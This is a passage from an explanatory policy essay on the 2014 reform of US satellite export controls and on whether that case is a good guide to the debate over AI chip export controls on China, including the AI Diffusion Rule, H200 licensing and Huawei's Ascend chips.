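On January 2, 2013, President Obama signed a defense authorization act that restored the president's power to take satellites off the Munitions List. Commerce and State published matching rules on May 13, 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) took effect on June 27, 2014 for radiation-hardened chips and on November 10 for nearly everything else.

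The chip rules had become outdated. In 2008 Van Atta and colleagues warned that miniaturization was making ordinary chips resistant to radiation as a side effect, and that these chips might soon meet the ITAR's criteria. Under the see-through rule, a Japanese video game containing such a chip could have counted as an American munition.

The FAA's *Export Control Reform Spacecraft/Satellites* (2014) summarizes how the two departments divided the list:

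| | Moved to Commerce | Stayed with State |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spacecraft | Commercial communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites, planetary probes and rovers | Those with military or intelligence functions, more capable imaging satellites, some crewed spacecraft |
| Parts | Radiation-hardened chips and hundreds of thousands of other parts | Sixteen technologies, including some star trackers, atomic clocks and large antennas |
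| Services | Most support for the satellites that moved | Help with fitting a satellite to a foreign rocket or analyzing a failed launch |

Some companies asked the State Department to stop controlling anything with an established commercial use. The department refused, saying in the Federal Register that it wanted to control articles based on what they could do, not who used them. It also kept control of launch-failure analysis, regardless of who had built the satellite, so advice like that given to China after the Intelsat 708 crash would still need its approval.

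The see-through rule ended for most commercial satellites. An integral part on the Munitions List no longer brings a satellite under the ITAR if the satellite falls under the EAR. A satellite built abroad generally falls outside the EAR as well if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value.

For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, the threshold is zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it both to the country where the satellite is launched and to the country that will control it in orbit. A French satellite with one $10,000 American radiation-hardened chip can therefore go to an Indonesian operator without US approval if it launches from French Guiana, but a launch from China needs a license, which Commerce's policy is to deny. One commenter asked for a 25 percent threshold for China too. Commerce replied that the 2013 law ruled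 this out, and that it would have kept the threshold at zero for security reasons even without the law.

The reform thus removed much of the reason to avoid American parts, except in satellites that involved China. Kevin Wolf, who had signed the Commerce rules as an assistant secretary and later advised companies on export law, said this was partly the intention in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Wolf, 2019). He said that foreign companies exclude controlled American items when they work with China or plan to sell there, but generally not otherwise.

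That division can mean paying for two sets of suppliers. A company with customers in both China and Europe might still prefer to make everything without controlled American parts, as Sodern did with its star trackers.

### After the reform

It is unclear whether the reform brought lost business back. The rise to a 69 percent share came before the new rules, so they cannot have caused it. Satellites ordered after November 2014 would mostly have launched in late 2017 or later, but from 2019 SpaceX was launching thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network. These distort any simple count of American-built satellites, much as Iridium did in the 1990s. Thales continued to buy American parts, but this does not settle the question because it also bought them under the ITAR.

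The Satellite Industry Association, which campaigned for the reform for more than 15 years, complains in *Export Control Reform* that much satellite technology remains restricted, including star trackers and electric propulsion. It asks for continued reviews so that ITAR-free components do not keep American companies from competing abroad.

In October 2024 the US government announced the first major update to its space export controls in ten years. The law firm Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024) describes four rules. One, a final rule, removed license requirements for certain spacecraft and related items going to Australia, Canada and Britain. Another, an interim final rule, removed them for certain parts, but not whole spacecraft, going to more than thirty allied countries, and eased controls on over seventy types of parts.

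The other two rules were proposals, open for comment until November 22, 2024. They would have moved export control of spacecraft that service others in orbit from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and created license exceptions for space tourism, research and certain NASA programs. Commerce's proposed exception excluded countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

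## The satellite case in the debate over AI chip export controls

AI chips fall under the EAR, not the ITAR, but since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted them far more tightly than most dual-use goods. Some opponents of these restrictions cite the satellites as a warning that American chipmakers will lose their foreign customers too.

### The rules on AI chips

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from the American machines and software needed to make them. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with slightly weaker models for the Chinese market, and in 2023 the Bureau extended its controls to those models. In 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

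The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further by setting limits worldwide. The United States and 18 partner countries were exempt from licensing, while China, Russia and North Korea could expect refusal. Most other countries could import chips only up to a cap on total computing power, though the Bureau could give individual data centers a general authorization. The cap covered 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, according to *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) from ITIF, an American technology think tank. The Trump administration rescinded the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Countries that felt shut out had asked for the repeal, according to AFP's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* (2025).

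The administration has also loosened the controls on China. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20, an Nvidia chip with reduced performance, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a Bureau rule of January 13, 2026 that permits exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips.

Few H200s seem to have arrived. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers licenses that the Bureau approved between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped." In July the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then China was also restricting imports. In August it let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent,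 case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

### Who cites the satellites

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), uses the precedent most directly. In a CEPA article on export controls, he lists satellites among six technologies where he thinks the controls damaged American industry without weakening its opponents. He expects chip controls to produce a stronger Chinese chip industry. In *H200*, an earlier version that he republished during the debate over H200 sales, he also predicts "similar outcomes" from the AI Diffusion Rule.

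Lewis is right that American components brought European satellites under US export controls, and that Europe subsidized replacements. But he overstates the scale and success of the effort. He says that Europe created its own component makers with European Union subsidies, but the main program was small and run by ESA, which is not an EU body. By Eurospace's estimate, most of the electronics in European satellites were still American in 2013. He also says that the ITAR-free label succeeded in attracting foreign customers. It attracted ten orders, half of them from China and Hong Kong, and the satellites turned out to include controlled American chips.

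His remark that China "simply moved on" with its Long March rockets is misleading too. China was already launching American satellites on them in the 1990s, and the controls then took away most of its Western customers.

Others rely on the fall in American market share. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, and Emily Benson call satellites the most notable earlier case of design-out. They say the American share of the world market fell from 75 to 25 percent in a few years. The U.S. Air Force study found a much smaller fall, from 63 to 42 percent of revenue, and that fall began too early for the ITAR to explain all of it.

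*Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) says the transfer of satellites to the Munitions List contributed to a fall in the American share of the components market from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. But the transfer took effect in March 1999, when most of that period was over.

Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, uses the precedent without market-share figures. His 2020 Defense News article *A slippery slope* describes how demand for ITAR-free goods spread beyond satellites. In 2017, for example, the German defense ministry asked for ITAR-free assault rifles. Jones feared that new Commerce Department rules aimed at Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that also designs AI chips, would lead to "EAR-free" products. His use of the case is more careful because a buyer's demand for ITAR-free rifles is evidence of an incentive, even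 if nobody knows how many sales were lost. The department did tighten its rules on chips for Huawei later in 2020.

*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes by contrast that satellite controls did limit China's access to satellite technology for a time, partly because only a few countries had suppliers. The effect faded as the technology spread. According to the study, controls on AI technology are likely to buy time at best, but even a temporary delay could be worth having.

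Many critics make the design-out argument without mentioning satellites. ITIF warned that the caps in the Diffusion Rule would create openings for Chinese companies. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips will push China to develop better ones. AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed the controls for a fall in his company's share of the Chinese market from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, and the fall is partly the direct effect of a ban on selling there.

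Reinsch's CSIS column *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, written two years after the October 2022 controls, distinguishes designing out from "designing around." Designing around means inventing a method that does not need the American technology, such as stacking several weaker chips to match a stronger one. Sodern's star tracker was a case of designing out. Reinsch's examples from China are mostly of designing around, and the satellite case offers little evidence about that.

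### Wolf's test

In *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* (2023), former Commerce official Kevin Wolf gave a House subcommittee a test for controls on commercial goods that does not depend on any precedent. A control should make it impossible or harder for the target to get the goods from any source, and it should avoid handing an American company's lost income to foreign competitors, who could use it to overtake that company. Wolf added that uncertainty about future rules can be enough to make foreign customers design harmless American parts out of their products.

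Wolf's main remedy is for allies with their own producers to impose similar controls. Communications Daily's *Satellite Filings Seek Tweaks to Commerce, State, Export Controls* (2019) reports that he similarly wanted the United States to coordinate its controls on commercial satellite parts with other countries.

The satellite controls failed both halves of the test, though only on a small scale, because Chinese operators bought European satellites and Thales got the money. The chip controls have done better at closing off other sources. The United States acted alone in October 2022, but its allies later adopted similar controls after a major diplomatic effort, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Wolf cautioned in 2023 that Japanese and Dutch law was narrower than American law, so toolmakers in those countries could still sell China some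 things that their American rivals could not.

The second half of the test is harder to pass with chips. Huawei is gaining Nvidia's Chinese sales, and no agreement with allies can stop a Chinese company from selling in China. Allies can only limit how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can make.

### The case for the chip controls

Defenders of the controls argue that China would be replacing American chips anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a 2006 Chinese government plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2014 plan set the goal of a world-leading industry by 2030. Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main controls.

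CNAS (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, adds that selling to China does not create lasting dependence, because Beijing wants its companies to stop using American technology as soon as they can. Recent events support this. After Washington approved H20 exports, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China. China's restrictions on the H200 are stronger evidence, because that chip is considerably better than the H20.

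Critics can reply that Beijing has already learned from years of controls not to depend on Nvidia, and that it is too late to lift them. Reinsch takes a middle position, that the controls accelerated China's policy but did not change it. This seems the most plausible reading. China was already spending heavily on chips in 2021, before the controls could have prompted it to, but they kept its companies from buying the best foreign chips in the meantime.

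Defenders of the controls also care more about delaying China's progress than about sales. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, saying in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible." In a text for the Hudson Institute, David Feith argues that computing power is likely to decide the competition in AI, because larger models and more experiments require it. He credits the controls with much of the growing gap between Chinese and American chips. According to CNAS, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, has called the controls his company's biggest constraint.

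Lewis accepts that controls can make an opponent's programs more expensive and its products less capable, but he doubts that the effect is large enough to give the United States an advantage or make up for the damage to U.S. industry. The two sides disagree mainly on this point, and evidence of lost sales is not enough to settle it.

On the risk to American companies outside China, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that American AI is still spreading worldwide, partly because foreign customers can use models over the internet. A customer in Brazil, for example, can use an American model without importing chips. But online access does not protect American chipmakers if the customer's government wants its own data centers.

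### How the two cases compare

| | Satellites under the ITAR | Chip controls on China | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers affected | Allies and rivals alike | Mainly China | Most of the world, with 18 partners exempt |
| Likely substitutes | European satellites and parts | Chinese chips | Chinese chips |
| How a foreign product escapes | It contains no ITAR parts | Its makers also avoid American tools and software | Its makers also avoid American tools and software |
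| Other supplier countries | Did not join | Partly joined | The main ones were exempt partners |

European companies had experience making satellites before 1999, and they could replace some of the parts they bought from America. AI chips are much harder to replace. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal commentary on the 2022 rules, notes that every high-end chip has some connection to the United States. Even a manufacturer with a finished design needs machines from a handful of companies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together make about 94 percent of chipmaking equipment, according to figures from Cremean (2025) in *AI Export Controls*. *A Seismic Shift* cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion.

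Under the see-through rule, the French manufacturer with one $10,000 American chip could free its satellite from ITAR by removing the chip. Commerce's foreign direct product rule reaches further, extending the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. A factory in Taiwan that makes an AI chip for a Chinese customer may therefore need a US license because of the machines it uses. To avoid that requirement, it would have to replace both those machines and its design software.

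The US government has even applied its export controls to a substitute for American chips. In May 2025 the Bureau concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls, and warned that anyone using them would also break the rules. The State Department had no such power under the ITAR over a satellite that really was ITAR-free.

This wider reach makes it harder to design out American technology but gives more companies a reason to try. Cremean argues that the rule forces allies to choose between American supply chains and markets that the United States has restricted, and that some will drop the American products. The closest equivalent to Thales is probably a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker whose machines contain American parts. If its own government allows the sale, it can reach Chinese customers by removing those parts, as Thales tried to do. Allied controls weaken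 that incentive because the machine would need a license at home even without American parts. Reinsch and Benson thought in 2023 that no country could yet make chips or equipment entirely free of American technology, but that this might change within a few years.

China is now basically self-sufficient in radiation-hardened chips, though still behind leading Western firms, according to MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics*. That fits CSET's view that controls delay a determined rival but do not stop it. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the ITAR, because radiation-hardened chips also reached China inside European satellites.

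### Huawei's chips in 2026

Chinese buyers are replacing American AI chips. Huawei's Eric Xu said in 2026 that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Overtaking Nvidia there is fairly easy while the American and Chinese governments are both holding down its sales.

Huawei's chips are still much weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared the two companies:

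| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | About 6 million |
| Speed of best chip, compared with Nvidia's H100 of 2022 | About half | About 3.5 times |
| Total computing power produced | About 4 percent of Nvidia's | |

They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturing partner SMIC cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's partner TSMC, because the controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips, linking thousands of them and eventually stacking circuits. But stacking will not reach its Ascend line until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to introduce it.

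The training version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters early, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

American licensing decisions could still matter more to China's supply than Huawei's progress. Huawei's output for the year, 1.5 million chips with half the computing power of an H100 each, equals about 750,000 H100s. If most of the 879,000 chips that the Bureau approved are H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, they would add more computing power than Huawei's output.

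Chip export controls on China have led to substitution, but the substitutes are worse and there are too few of them. The satellite case is a poor guide to AI chips because Chinese operators could buy a complete European communications satellite for slightly more than an ordinary one, while Chinese AI companies have no comparable supplier. The controls could still prove a mistake if Huawei improves faster than Epoch AI expects, or if the lost revenue slows Nvidia's research.

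### Limits that also bind allies

The satellite case is closer to the AI Diffusion Rule. Like the ITAR, the rule would have burdened buyers in friendly countries to keep technology from China. A data center company in India or Israel would have faced a cap, paperwork and the risk of Washington tightening the limits later. Sodern and Telesat turned away from American suppliers under the same conditions.

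Even so, the rule was milder than the ITAR in some ways. It exempted 18 close partners, whereas under the ITAR a French satellite maker needed a license for even a single chip. Approved data centers would have avoided the delays of case-by-case licensing. Substitution would also have been harder. Telesat turned to a European manufacturer, but a buyer subject to a cap would have had to choose Huawei, which could not satisfy its customers at home and whose chips the Bureau had said were illegal to use.

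A sudden loss of the world market to China was therefore unlikely. The risk would have been more serious over five or ten years, because a cap on American chips would have given Huawei a reason to build up production for export and foreign governments a reason to help it. Nobody can check this against sales figures, since the rule never took full effect. Even without the rule, Huawei is exploring markets abroad, including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A new worldwide cap would be much riskier once Huawei has chips to spare for these markets.
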